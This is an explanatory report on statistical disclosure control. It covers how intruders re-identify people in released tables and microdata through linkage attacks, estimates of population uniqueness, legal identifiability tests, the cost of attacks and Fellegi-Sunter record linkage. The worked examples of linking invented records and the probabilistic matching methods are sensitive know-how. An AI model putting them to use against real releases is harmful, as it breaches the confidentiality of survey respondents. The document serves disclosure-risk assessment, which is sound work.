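# How machine learning and public tools make it cheaper to re-identify people in released statistics

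## Released statistics and how people can be found in them

Statistical disclosure control is the branch of statistics concerned with publishing data about people, households and firms without revealing facts about any one of them. Its main users are national statistical offices, which collect answers under a promise of confidentiality, often legally binding, and rely on the public to keep answering. But their job is also to publish, and more detailed figures are more useful. In this field, an "intruder" is anyone who tries to identify individuals in published data, whether to cause harm or to test the release for the office.

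An intruder can seldom learn much about individuals from a release alone, so they usually compare it with a second file that contains names and look for people who appear in both. Deciding which records in two files describe the same person is called record linkage, and hospitals and census bureaus do it for ordinary reasons. It is called a linkage attack when someone uses it to learn about the people in a release. Machine learning, free software and language models have reduced the work linkage takes, so a release that looked safe ten years ago may need reassessing.

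### Tables and microdata

Statistical offices release data in two main forms. One is the table, which gives figures for groups. Tables about people are mostly frequency tables, which count the people in each cell. Tables about firms are more often magnitude tables, which add up a quantity such as turnover. Here is a frequency table for an invented village of 45 adults.

| Housing | Long-term illness | No long-term illness | Total |
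|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| Private tenant | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Sheltered housing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All adults | 10 | 35 | 45 |

Microdata are the records an office uses to make such tables, with one row per person, household or firm and no names. These five rows, also invented, could come from a health survey.

| Record | Age | Sex | District | Occupation | Long-term illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
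| 1 | 34 | F | Eastbrook | Teacher | Yes |
| 2 | 34 | F | Eastbrook | Bus driver | Yes |
| 3 | 58 | M | Eastbrook | Electrician | Yes |
| 4 | 71 | F | Hillside | Retired | No |
| 5 | 47 | M | Hillside | Shop manager | No |

Microdata are riskier than tables because a user can combine any of the columns, while a table fixes two or three. If a friend mentions that she answered the UK's Labour Force Survey, her age, occupation, education, marital status and employer's industry would probably be enough to find her row, according to Ritchie and Smith (2018) in *Confidentiality and linked data*.

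The office strips out direct identifiers such as names and passport numbers. An intruder can still use the linking variables, which appear both in the release and in some file with names. Much of the literature calls them quasi-identifiers. In the five rows above, they are age, sex, district and perhaps occupation, and the illness column holds what the intruder wants to learn. Which columns are linking variables and which are confidential depends on the setting. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, gives the example of a year of birth, which can single a person out within a family but not within a school class. Income is confidential in some countries and a linking variable in others.

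### A linkage attack on five rows

Suppose the intruder has a local walking club's membership list and knows that all three members answered the survey.

| Name (invented) | Age | Sex | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Alder | 34 | F | Eastbrook |
| Tom Birch | 58 | M | Eastbrook |
| Paul Cedar | 46 | M | Hillside |

The intruder first finds the columns that the two files share, which are age, sex and district. Occupation does not help, because the club does not record it. The intruder then compares every name with every record, fifteen pairs in all.

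Tom Birch matches only record 3 on all three variables, so that record is his, and the intruder learns that he is an electrician with a long-term illness. Ruth Alder matches records 1 and 2, and nothing on the club's list can separate them. But both women have a long-term illness, so the intruder learns that she has one. Paul Cedar matches no record exactly. Record 5 is one year off, which could mean that the club's list is out of date or that the record belongs to another man. The intruder knows that Cedar took part, and the file has only one Hillside man, so record 5 must be his. Without that knowledge, a rule requiring exact matches would miss him, but a looser rule would produce false matches.

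The first two cases show the two kinds of disclosure. The standard European manual, the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), defines identity disclosure as linking a person's identity to a released record, and attribute disclosure as linking a released or estimated value to the person. Tom Birch suffered both, and Ruth Alder suffered only attribute disclosure. One popular safeguard, k-anonymity, requires at least k records to share each combination of linking variables that appears in the data. This limits the chance of picking the right record to 1 in k, but Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) point out in *The future of statistical disclosure control* that it does not prevent attribute disclosure when those k records all carry much the same confidential value.

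Tables have the same problem. In the village above, anyone who knows that a neighbour lives in sheltered housing can tell that the neighbour has a long-term illness, because the table shows zero sheltered-housing residents without one. The one private tenant who is ill can also tell that none of the other eight is. Statistical offices therefore worry about counts of zero as well as counts of one.

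Several tables together reveal more about people than one table does. The handbook by Hundepool and colleagues describes an area with 184 residents in the 2001 UK census. One table showed only one man aged 50 to 59, one man aged 85 or over and one woman aged 60 to 64. A second table gave the health of the same people, and without disclosure control, anyone living there could have learned that the oldest man was in poor health. An intruder can also subtract one table from another. The handbook gives a made-up example of two tables for the same place with slightly different boundaries. One counts 55 women who live alone and work more than 30 hours a week, and the other counts 54. Subtracting them isolates one woman in the small area between the boundaries, for which nobody meant to publish anything.

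### Correct and false matches

The attack on the walking club was easy because the intruder knew who had taken part, which intruders usually don't know. If the survey sampled only some residents and Eastbrook has four men aged 58, then Tom Birch matches record 3 perfectly but has only a one in four chance of being the man it describes. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer give the general rule that no match is ever fully certain, because the target may have a "statistical twin" in the data or may not be in the data at all.

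Statistical offices can measure the risk of re-identification. Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, describes two measures from the work of the statistician Chris Skinner. For each combination of values of the linking variables, f is the number of records in the file with that combination and F is the number of people in the population with it. The first measure counts the combinations for which f and F both equal 1, which gives the number of people who are unique in both the file and the population. The second adds up 1/F over all combinations with f equal to 1, which gives the expected number of correct matches if an intruder picks at random among the people who fit each combination.

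Records 3, 4 and 5 are each unique in the file. If four people in the population fit record 3, one fits record 4 and ten fit record 5, the first measure is 1 and the second is 0.25 + 1 + 0.1, or 1.35. The office seldom knows F for every combination, so it has to estimate it with a model.

A claimed match is one the intruder asserts. It is correct if the two records belong to the same person and false otherwise. Precision is the share of claimed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of all true matches that the method finds. An intruder with a full population register who claimed matches for those three records could expect a precision of 45 percent (1.35 out of 3) and a recall of 27 percent (1.35 out of the 5 people in the file). The two figures are easy to confuse in reports of attacks. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* describes a test in which the lab's members linked public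 profiles from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share health and genetic data, to voter lists and other public information. Between 84 and 97 percent of the names they proposed were right. This figure is a precision, so it doesn't show how many profiles got no name.

False matches can do harm too. A neighbour who wrongly matches record 3 to Tom Birch will believe he is ill and may treat him accordingly. False matches can also damage the office's reputation. Ritchie and Smith describe a 2014 test in which the UK's Department of Energy and Climate Change asked data experts and members of the public to identify people in a protected file of energy data. The department had the names, so it could check the answers. Nobody identified anyone correctly, but participants made a number of false identifications, and the department decided not to release the file. It argued that data that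 only appeared identifiable posed much the same risk to its reputation as data that really was.

### How many people are unique?

The best-known figure in this field comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which estimated from the 1990 census that 87 percent of Americans, 216 million out of 248 million, were likely to be unique on ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, had bought the voter registration list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. At the time, many US states were passing on hospital records that left out names but kept those three variables. Cambridge's five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations, far more than the number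 of voters.

The census does not publish birth dates, so she had to estimate how many people in each ZIP code had a unique combination of birth date and sex. She split the residents into age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations. For ages 19 to 24, that number is 365 days × 2 sexes × 6 years, or 4,380. If a ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer residents of that age, she counted them all as likely unique. Otherwise she counted none.

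Six years later, Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center repeated Sweeney's estimate and got a lower number. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) used counts by sex and single year of age and assumed that births were spread evenly over the year. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and a birth year, the expected number who share their birthday with none of the others is n × (364/365)^(n−1). Summed over the country, this gave an estimate that 63 percent of the population was unique by ZIP code, sex and date of birth in 2000, and 61 percent in 1990. Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's data collection and could not fully explain the gap, though he suspected it came from the way the 1990 census tabulated ZIP codes.

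Her counting rule probably explains a good part of it. If 365 women in one ZIP code were born in the same year, there are as many possible birthdays as women, so the rule counts all of them as unique. If their birthdays are random, Golle's formula gives only about 134 women who don't share a birthday with any of the others.

For anyone planning a release, Golle's other results are more useful than the headline figure. Golle found that 4.2 percent of the population was unique by ZIP code, sex, and month and year of birth, and 0.2 percent when only the year of birth was used. With the full birth date, sex and county, the figure was 14.8 percent, close to Sweeney's 18 percent. Risk was fairly flat up to age 50 and then climbed quickly, so health data on old people need more care. To identify someone who is unique in the data, an intruder still needs a file with that person's name and correct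 birth date.

### The main protections

Disclosure control works by releasing less detail, altering the data, or limiting who sees them. Sampling releases records for only part of the population, so an intruder cannot be sure a given person is in the file. Shlomo recounts that statisticians once wrongly thought this was enough protection. Coarser categories would replace Tom Birch's age, 58, with a band such as 55 to 64, or Eastbrook with its county. Top-coding replaces every value above a limit with the limit itself, so nobody in a file appears older than, say, 85. Suppression blanks out a risky value or table cell. It usually blanks out some harmless cells too, because a reader could otherwise work out the missing number from the totals.

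Other methods change the data. Swapping exchanges the locations of similar households before the office makes its tables, so no small count is certain to be accurate. Adding noise means making small random changes to the figures. Under differential privacy, the office calibrates this noise so that any one person's record has a provably limited effect on what it publishes. Synthetic records are artificial records generated from a statistical model of the real file.

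Restricted access keeps most of the detail in the data and controls the users, who typically work in a secure room or over a secure connection while staff check the results they take away. Many offices organise this around the "Five Safes", a framework that covers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs. All of these methods make the data less accurate or less convenient to use. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer remark that the risk can be brought to zero only by publishing nothing.

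### The warning of 2018

Writing on linked data in a 2018 review of these methods for the UK's Government Statistical Service, Ritchie and Smith advised statistical offices to assume that malicious people have ready access to state-of-the-art machine learning. Researchers increasingly publish code with their papers, and competition sites such as Kaggle regularly set challenges in removing duplicates and merging data sources, which are forms of record linkage. Cheaper methods also matter in law, because the cost and time needed to identify someone help determine whether data count as personal.

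Ritchie and Smith called the size of the added risk "a tricky issue that merits further investigation", and their evidence was mixed. In 2011 their university had attacked a set of well-known published tables protected by suppression. Its program, which used no machine learning, recovered every missing cell to the same precision as the published ones. But specialists in linkage complained far more about poor matches than about dangerous ones, and an intruder using learning methods still needed the skill to set the problem up properly. Ritchie and Smith expected tables to keep some protection, because they cover few variables at a time and often carry sampling error. They were more pessimistic about microdata that leave the office's control, and thought the potential for identification there would probably grow exponentially. They also noted that one can estimate a learned model's performance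 only on data it has already seen. An intruder whose file has no names has no correct answers to check the matches against.

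## Setting out who might try, with what data and at what cost

The risk of a release depends on who tries to re-identify people in it and what data they already hold. An assessment therefore starts with a written scenario describing an intruder the office considers plausible. The scenario states whom the intruder wants to find, whether they know that person is in the file, which linking variables they have, how old and accurate these are, and what the attempt would cost. Without a scenario, an office can't say which columns are linking variables, so it can't count how many records are unique on them. Mackey and Purdam, of the University of Manchester, write that it is now generally accepted that choosing the linking variables comes before the risk analysis.

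### Whom the intruder wants to find

Gerhard Paass, a German researcher, simulated attacks on two official surveys in 1988. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes three of his scenarios. In one, a public prosecutor wants a businessman's property data and already knows his profession, benefits, insurance and types of income. In another, a journalist picks any record and tries to identify the person it describes. In the third, a company wants to know whether some of its employees have a second job.

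Each aim calls for a different risk figure. In the invented health survey, records 3, 4 and 5 fit four people, one person and ten people in the population, respectively. A prosecutor who is after Tom Birch, and doesn't know whether he took part, has a one in four chance of being right about record 3. A journalist can pick record 4, the easiest, because only one person fits it. An intruder who wants to identify everyone, and claims a match for all three records, can expect 1.35 correct matches. An office that reports only the average risk would miss the journalist's easy target. Identifying one person may be enough to cause harm. Ritchie and Smith point out that Church of England staff records that include gender would identify its first female bishop.

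UK practice has long centred on the "motivated intruder". In the ICO's 2012 code, as Tudor and colleagues summarise it, this person starts with no prior knowledge, takes all reasonable steps to identify someone, and is reasonably competent but has no specialist hacking skills or equipment. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection regulators, list many more possible intruders, including neighbours and colleagues, rogue employees, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals. An office need not consider all of them every time, but one scenario can't cover both a neighbour with detailed knowledge of a few people and a data company with a little information on millions.

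### Whether they know the target is in the file

If the intruder knows that the target took part, the target's record is one of the f matching records in the file, and a random pick among them is right with probability 1/f. Otherwise, a matching record could belong to any of the F matching people in the population, so it is the target's with probability 1/F. For Tom Birch, those probabilities are 100 percent and 25 percent.

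For sample surveys, the intruder usually doesn't know who is in the data. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical office, describes its sampling only in broad terms, although Ritchie and Smith note that the exact criteria for its earnings survey have circulated in the past. People who answer a survey can tell their friends, but people in a sample taken from a census, typically 1 to 10 percent of the records, don't know they are in it, as the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* explains. The ONS always includes large firms in its business data, but even firms have some protection because the way a firm reports to the ONS may differ from what the public thinks the firm does. When Ritchie and Smith informally reviewed a survey of business research spending in the 2000s, they concluded that a user was considerably more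 likely to guess a respondent's identity wrongly than rightly, even for the largest companies.

Administrative data, which public bodies and companies collect while providing a service, remove most of this doubt about whether a person is in the file. Everyone who has paid employment taxes should be in the tax authority's records. A given driver may not be in one insurer's file, but is almost certainly in a file that pools all insurers' data, and organisations often keep records of former clients. A linked file is also vulnerable because each organisation that supplied data still holds a complete and exact copy of its own part. Ritchie and Smith report the criticism that disclosure research exaggerates what intruders know, but reject it for linked files of this kind.

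Some assessors assume a worst-case intruder. *Assessing the risk of re-identification arising from an attack on anonymised data* (Antoniou, Dossena and colleagues, 2022) models one who knows that a patient is in a hospital file and knows all of that patient's linking variables. If the intruder has the whole file and it is k-anonymous, the chance of re-identifying the patient is at most 1 in k. For medical data in the US and Canada, the paper cites risk limits of 0.33 for release to a highly trusted recipient, which requires groups of at least about 3 patients with the same linking variables, and 0.05 to 0.09 for public release, which requires groups of at least 11 to 20.

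Their model also covers an intruder who gets only a random part of the file. The chance of re-identifying the target is then 1/k times the probability that the part contains at least one patient from the target's group. With 1,000 patients in groups of three, an intruder with a random tenth of the file has a 9 percent chance of success, down from 33 percent with the whole file. Releasing only a random tenth would give the same protection, as long as nobody knows who is in it.

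### Which variables they hold, and how good these are

A low risk score means little if the assessment leaves out linking variables that an intruder could have. In September 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over a database of one million patients that the company called anonymous. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that IQVIA had commissioned two assessments, which rated the risk as low, and cited a k-anonymity result in its defence. The authority replied that k-anonymity works on only some of the attributes. Each patient had a code that stayed the same over time and linked all their diagnoses, prescriptions and vaccinations, along with their year of birth, sex and location. Someone who knew the dates of two or three of those events could have used them as linking variables. The free-text fields were worse,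 because doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into them.

Outside data are also often wrong or out of date. For example, the UK has in the past issued the same temporary National Insurance number to several people at different times, so some individuals in linked earnings data appear to change sex repeatedly. Ritchie and Smith add that organisations clean administrative data well enough to run a service, but not to the standard that statistical work needs. Files also become less dangerous with age, because people move and change jobs and the confidential facts lose their value.

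New outside data can remove that protection. Norway puts individuals' salary and tax details online. Ritchie and Smith think that if the UK did the same, people in the Labour Force Survey files that academics already hold would probably become identifiable with minimal effort. The ONS could ask for the copies back, but it couldn't be sure of getting them all, and asking might make people curious about what the files contain. So the office should date each scenario and, as both the ICO and the EDPB advise, review it from time to time.

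### Why cost is part of the legal test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover anonymous data, so a statistical office needs to know whether anyone in a release is "identifiable". Under Recital 26, in the GDPR's preamble, this depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given factors such as the cost and time needed, the technology available and how it is likely to develop. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reads the case law as requiring that the chance of identification be insignificant in reality, though not necessarily zero. The chance may be insignificant because identification is impossible, because the law prohibits the means, or because identification would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. UK official statisticians similarly ask whether identifying someone would take disproportionate time, effort and expertise.

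Skills an intruder can hire count as the intruder's own. In an example from the EDPB, a company wants to share data with a business partner that could not carry out a certain re-identification technique itself but could easily pay someone who can. The technique still counts as a means the partner is reasonably likely to use. By the same reasoning, a cheap tool that does a specialist's work should count too.

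In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body, had passed people's comments to an outside firm with codes in place of names. The EDPB takes the ruling to mean that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But the court also held that the board's duty to tell people who their data would go to depended on the board's own position when it collected the data, even if the comments were anonymous to the firm. A statistical office might therefore give a research institute a file that is anonymous for the institute but remains personal data for the office, which holds the names. If the institute is likely to pass the file to someone who could identify people, the file is no longer anonymous for the institute either.

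Public releases get no such benefit, because anyone can read them. In an earlier case, *OC v Commission*, the court considered a press release from the point of view of investigative journalists, who have better research skills than the average reader. Paass's journalist scenario is therefore a good starting point for any public file.

The European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data in November 2025. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add an amendment on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the GDPR's test still applies.

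The UK regulator, the ICO, published its current guidance on anonymisation on 28 March 2025, according to the law firm RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. Under the guidance, organisations should set aside purely hypothetical risks and consider what is reasonably likely in the circumstances, with the motivated intruder as a good starting point. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the more feasible and cost-effective a method becomes, the more an organisation should treat it as reasonably likely to be used. A release can therefore move closer to being personal data even if the release itself doesn't change.

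Courts also want evidence. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a UK campaign group, asked the Department of Health for detailed abortion statistics, and the department withheld counts below ten. In 2011 the High Court concluded that the figures were not personal data. According to Tudor and colleagues, a key reason was that the department could offer no practical evidence that anyone might be re-identified. An office that writes down its scenario, its cost estimate and its test results can much more easily defend a release or a refusal.

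Legal bans and contracts give only limited protection against re-identification. The EDPB accepts the general assumption that people obey the law, unless there is concrete evidence that they are likely to break it, such as earlier breaches in comparable situations. It does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition, and wants contracts used only to supplement technical protection.

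### What an attack costs

An intruder may have to pay for outside data, skilled labour, computing and verification. Outside data can be free, or unnecessary if the intruder is a neighbour who already knows the relevant facts. The UK National Statistician's *Confidentiality of Official Statistics* (2012) mentions Google Maps and the company register as information that technology has made available to most people, and Sweeney bought a voter list for twenty dollars.

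Cleaning the files, deciding how to compare them and judging the doubtful pairs all take skilled labour. Ritchie and Smith thought in 2018 that simple measures, such as swapping some records and rounding values, might confuse all but the most experienced analysts. That protection relies on skill being scarce, and machine learning, free software and language models all make it less scarce. Computing is a minor cost for most jobs of this size. Comparing 1,000 names with 50,000 records means checking 50 million pairs, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

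Verification means finding out whether a claimed match is correct. A statistical office that runs a test can look up the answer, but an intruder has to ask the person, find another source, or act on the claim and see what happens. These costs combine as follows:

cost per correct match = (fixed cost + cost per claim × claims) / (claims × precision)

Suppose an intruder buys outside data for £10,000 and pays £10 in labour for each of 1,000 claims, of which 40 percent are correct. All the figures in this example are invented. The total is £20,000 for 400 correct matches, or £50 each. If software cuts the labour to £1 per claim, the total falls to £11,000 and the cost per correct match to £27.50. The table shows what happens when other costs change.

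| Invented case, 1,000 claims at 40% precision | Total cost | Cost per correct match |
|---|---|---|
| Bought data, labour at £10 per claim | £20,000 | £50.00 |
| Bought data, labour at £1 per claim | £11,000 | £27.50 |
| Bought data, free labour | £10,000 | £25.00 |
| Data already in hand, labour at £1 per claim | £1,000 | £2.50 |
| Bought data, labour at £1 per claim, each claim checked for £20 | £31,000 | £77.50 |

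Cutting labour by 90 percent reduces the total cost by less than half, because the intruder still has to pay for the data. Intruders who already own a good file on many people, such as data brokers or large employers, save a much larger share. Cheaper labour therefore increases the risk most in scenarios where the intruder already has the data.

The intruder in the first four rows has 400 correct claims and 600 false ones and can't tell which are which. Checking them all would cost £20,000, more than the rest of the automated attack combined. Some statistical offices rely on this uncertainty. For the 2011 census, UK policy was that no statistics should identify anyone "with a high degree of confidence", and Tudor and colleagues took this to mean, at a minimum, that most claims should prove wrong. A release that allowed 40 percent precision would meet that minimum but fail all the medical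 limits that Antoniou and colleagues cite, and it would be hard to call a 40 percent chance "insignificant" under the EDPB's test.

Overall precision can also hide people at much higher risk. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims concern people over 85 and that 90 of those are correct. The other 900 claims would be right only 34 percent of the time. An intruder who knows that very old people are rare would trust the claims about people over 85 and ignore the rest. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it, so the office should calculate precision separately for the groups most at risk.

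### Whether an attack pays

An intruder who is after money needs each correct match to bring in more than its own cost plus the losses from false matches. At 40 percent precision, there are 1.5 false matches for every correct one. If acting on a false match wastes £20, each correct match in the automated case must bring in more than £57.50, which is the £27.50 it cost plus £30 lost on false matches.

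Ritchie and Smith argue that few official datasets are worth this much. They accept exceptions, such as abortion data in the UK, and mention concerns in other countries that criminals attack official data for extortion, but they don't think these cases should set the standard for every release. They describe how Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the argument that data from a survey of business innovation had so little commercial value that nobody would gain by identifying the firms. Eurostat released the file under licence and acknowledged that firms in it were identifiable, so an attacker could not embarrass it by identifying them. German data protection law has a similar concept, "de facto anonymisation", under which data count as anonymous if re-identifying them would take more time and resources than the result is worth.

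The EDPB is warier of arguments about motive, and cautions against relying on "lack of motivation" because motives are hard to demonstrate and can change, and because people also identify others by accident. It does allow an assessor to weigh the value of the identified data against the cost and effort of getting them and the risks to the intruder. This approach seems sounder, but its result can change as costs fall. If a correct match is worth £40 and false ones cost nothing, the attack in the example loses money at £50 per match and makes money at £27.50.

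These calculations would not deter someone who only wants to discredit the office, because they need one correct match and can stop checking once they find it. At 40 percent precision, that takes two and a half checks on average, or £50 at £20 each.

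## Linking two files with match weights and distances

The method used to link two files partly determines how many people an intruder can find in a release and how much labour that takes. The standard method dates from 1959, when Howard Newcombe, a Canadian geneticist, and his colleagues described how a computer could link marriage and birth records by weighing the evidence from each shared field. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's statistical office, turned the idea into a formal model, which is still widely used, according to Murray (2016) in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*. Claims that machine learning has improved linkage should therefore be tested against this model.

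### Preparing and comparing the records

Linking begins with standardising, which means putting the fields that both files share into the same form. In ordinary linkage, names cause much of the difficulty, and Ritchie and Smith describe widely available tools that recognise Pete, Peter and P as versions of one name. A release has no names, so an intruder has to reconcile ages from different years, district boundaries that have moved, and occupations that one file gives as free text and the other as codes. If the office has released ages in bands, the intruder puts the ages in the outside file into the same bands.

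Suppose an intruder has a list of 1,000 named people, all of whom appear in a release of 10,000 records. Pairing each person with each record gives 10 million pairs, of which only 1,000 are true matches. The intruder can save work by comparing only pairs that agree on some field, which is called blocking. If the release covers 100 districts of equal size, blocking on district cuts the 10 million pairs to 100,000.

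But if a person's district is wrong or out of date in either file, the program never compares their two records. Ritchie and Smith give the example of blocking on surname, which misses people who took a spouse's name. Careful linkers therefore block more than once. A second pass on birth year, with 80 equally common years, adds about 125,000 pairs, and the intruder then misses a true match only if both district and birth year disagree.

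For each remaining pair, the program compares the fields and stores the results as a list, which statisticians call a comparison vector. In the simplest version, 1 means a field agrees and 0 means it differs. Comparing Tom Birch from the walking club with record 3 in the health survey on age, sex and district gives (1, 1, 1). Comparing Paul Cedar with record 5 gives (0, 1, 1) because their ages are a year apart. A program can also store degrees of agreement, such as "one year apart" or a score for how similar two spellings are.

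### The Fellegi-Sunter model

The model uses two probabilities for each linking variable. The m probability is the chance that the variable agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, change jobs and make mistakes on forms. The u probability is the chance that the variable agrees when the records belong to different people. It is about 1/2 for sex, and 1/80 for birth year if birth years are spread evenly over 80 years.

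The likelihood ratio m/u is how many times more often the field agrees for true matches than for records of different people. The weight for agreement is log2(m/u), so each extra point doubles the likelihood ratio. If the field differs, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

| Linking variable | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
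| Sex | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.97 | −4.64 |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.0125 | 76 | 6.25 | −4.30 |
| District | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.49 | −3.31 |
| Occupation | 0.8 | 0.005 | 160 | 7.32 | −2.31 |

If a named person and a record agree on sex, birth year and district, the three weights add up to 13.71, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.96 × 76 × 90, or about 13,406. Only one of the 10,000 candidate records is right, so the odds before any comparison were 1 to 9,999. Multiplying these prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.34 to 1, or a probability of about 57 percent that the record is the right one. If occupation also agrees, the odds rise 160-fold and the probability reaches about 99.5 percent.

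Counting people gives the same answer. On average, 0.62 of the 9,999 strangers agree with the target on sex, birth year and district by chance, while the true record agrees on all three 84 percent of the time. A record that agrees on all three is therefore only slightly more likely to be the target's than a stranger's. If occupation must also agree, the expected number of matching strangers falls to 0.003.

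The prior odds also depend on the chance that the target is in the release. If that chance is one in ten, the odds fall to about 1 in 100,000. Agreement on three fields then gives a 12 percent probability of a match, and agreement on four gives 95.5 percent.

Two refinements improve the model. The first, which goes back to Newcombe, gives more weight to agreement on rare values. Agreement on an occupation that one person in 50 holds has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.02, or 40, while agreement on one that one person in 10,000 holds has a ratio of 8,000. The second gives near misses their own weight. Suppose that birth years are one year apart in 4 percent of true matches and 2.5 percent of pairs of strangers. The ratio is then 1.6, so a one-year gap like Paul Cedar's counts slightly in favour of a match, whereas the simple version of the model would have subtracted 4.3 points.

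### Estimating m and u without known matches

An intruder does not know which pairs are true matches, so they can't count how often the fields agree for the same person. Fellegi and Sunter proposed ways to estimate m and u from the files themselves, and the usual method today is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes an early use by Matthew Jaro, who matched a 1985 test census of Tampa, Florida, to an independent survey to see how many people the census had reached.

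EM works because true matches agree on several fields at once more often than chance would produce. If two files list the same 1,000 people, there are a million possible pairs. With the m and u values above for sex, birth year and district, about half the pairs agree on sex, 1.3 percent on birth year and 1.1 percent on district. If these agreements were independent, about 73 pairs would agree on all three, but the files would contain about 900 such pairs. A small unlabeled group of pairs that agree on nearly everything would explain the surplus.

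The algorithm starts with a guess, for example that one pair in 1,000 is a match, that m is 0.8 for every field and that u is the overall rate of agreement. It then repeats two steps:

1. It uses the current values to calculate, for each pattern of agreement, the probability that a pair with that pattern is a match. In the first round, pairs that agree on all three fields get 87 percent, and pairs that agree only on sex and birth year get 2 percent.
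2. It recalculates m and u as rates of agreement, counting each pair as a match to the extent of its probability. A pair at 87 percent counts as 0.87 of a match and 0.13 of a non-match.

After one round, the m values for sex, birth year and district move from 0.8 to about 0.90, 0.84 and 0.84. Further rounds bring them to the true values of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.9, although the program is never given the correct pairs. Ritchie and Smith raised the problem in 2018 that an intruder has no correct answers to learn from, and this method partly solves it. It also reduces the skilled labour needed, because nobody has to label examples or choose weights by hand.

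EM finds the two groups of pairs that best explain the counts, and these groups may not be matches and non-matches. In files with surnames and addresses, they can instead be pairs from the same household and all other pairs. This risk is greatest when the files have few people in common, because the true matches then have little effect on the counts.

### Thresholds and human review

The intruder, or the office running a test, still has to decide which scores count as a match. Under Fellegi and Sunter's rule, the user limits the share of non-matching pairs that the program may link and the share of true matches that it may reject. The program ranks the patterns of agreement by weight. It links pairs from the highest weight down until it would break the first limit, and rejects pairs from the lowest weight up until it would break the second. A person judges the remaining pairs. *Scaling Bayesian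 Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) explains that Fellegi and Sunter proved no other rule with the same limits leaves fewer pairs for a person to judge.

Here is the result of linking the 1,000 names to the 10,000 records without blocking, if the user lets the program link one non-matching pair in a million and reject 5 percent of true matches.

| Fields that agree | Total weight | True matches | False matches | Decision |
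|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 21.0 | 670 | 3 | Link |
| All but sex | 15.4 | 14 | 3 | Link |
| All but occupation | 11.4 | 168 | 622 | Review |
| All but district | 11.2 | 74 | 309 | Review |
| All but birth year | 10.5 | 35 | 247 | Review |
| Two or fewer | below 6 | 39 | nearly 10 million | Reject |

The program links 690 pairs, of which 684 are correct, for a precision of 99 percent and a recall of 68 percent. It leaves another 1,455 pairs for review, and fewer than one in five of these are true matches. A reviewer can sort them only with information that the program did not use, such as a detail in another column of the release that fits something the intruder knows about the person. An intruder with no such information can drop all of these pairs or accept them all as matches. Accepting them all would raise recall to 96 percent and cut precision to 45 percent. Learned classifiers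 also have the most room to improve on the model among these pairs.

Even a low limit on false links can allow many of them, because the limit is a share of all non-matching pairs. A limit of one in 10,000 would allow about 1,000 false links among 10 million such pairs, as many as there are true matches. Readers therefore can't tell much about precision from this rate alone.

In practice, people rarely set thresholds as neatly as the theory suggests. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice subjective and says that analysts base it on manual review of pairs or on measures of linkage quality at different thresholds. A statistical office can choose well because it knows which pairs truly match, but an intruder has to rely on estimated match probabilities, which are only as accurate as the model that produced them.

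### When the fields are not independent

The example adds up the weights, which is valid only if the fields agree or differ independently of each other, both for true matches and for strangers. Statisticians assume this mainly for convenience because, as Murray notes, the data usually cannot support a model with a separate probability for every combination of agreements.

Suppose the target is a welder in a district where one man in five is a welder at the shipyard. In the whole population, only one pair of strangers in 200 has the same occupation, so the model multiplies the odds of a match by 160 and gives a match probability of 99.5 percent. But one in five male strangers in that district will also be a welder, so the correct factor is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the true probability is about 84 percent.

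Dependence between fields can also hide true matches. Someone who moves to another city often changes jobs too, so their district and occupation go out of date together. The model subtracts points for both, as if they were separate signs that the records belong to different people.

The independence assumption matters more for re-identification than for ordinary linkage, where a name and a full date of birth provide most of the evidence for a match. A release contains age, education, marital status, occupation and district, which are all related. Murray describes log-linear models, which add terms for fields that tend to agree together, and other researchers have developed tests of the independence assumption. Log-linear models need more data, and someone has to choose which terms to include.

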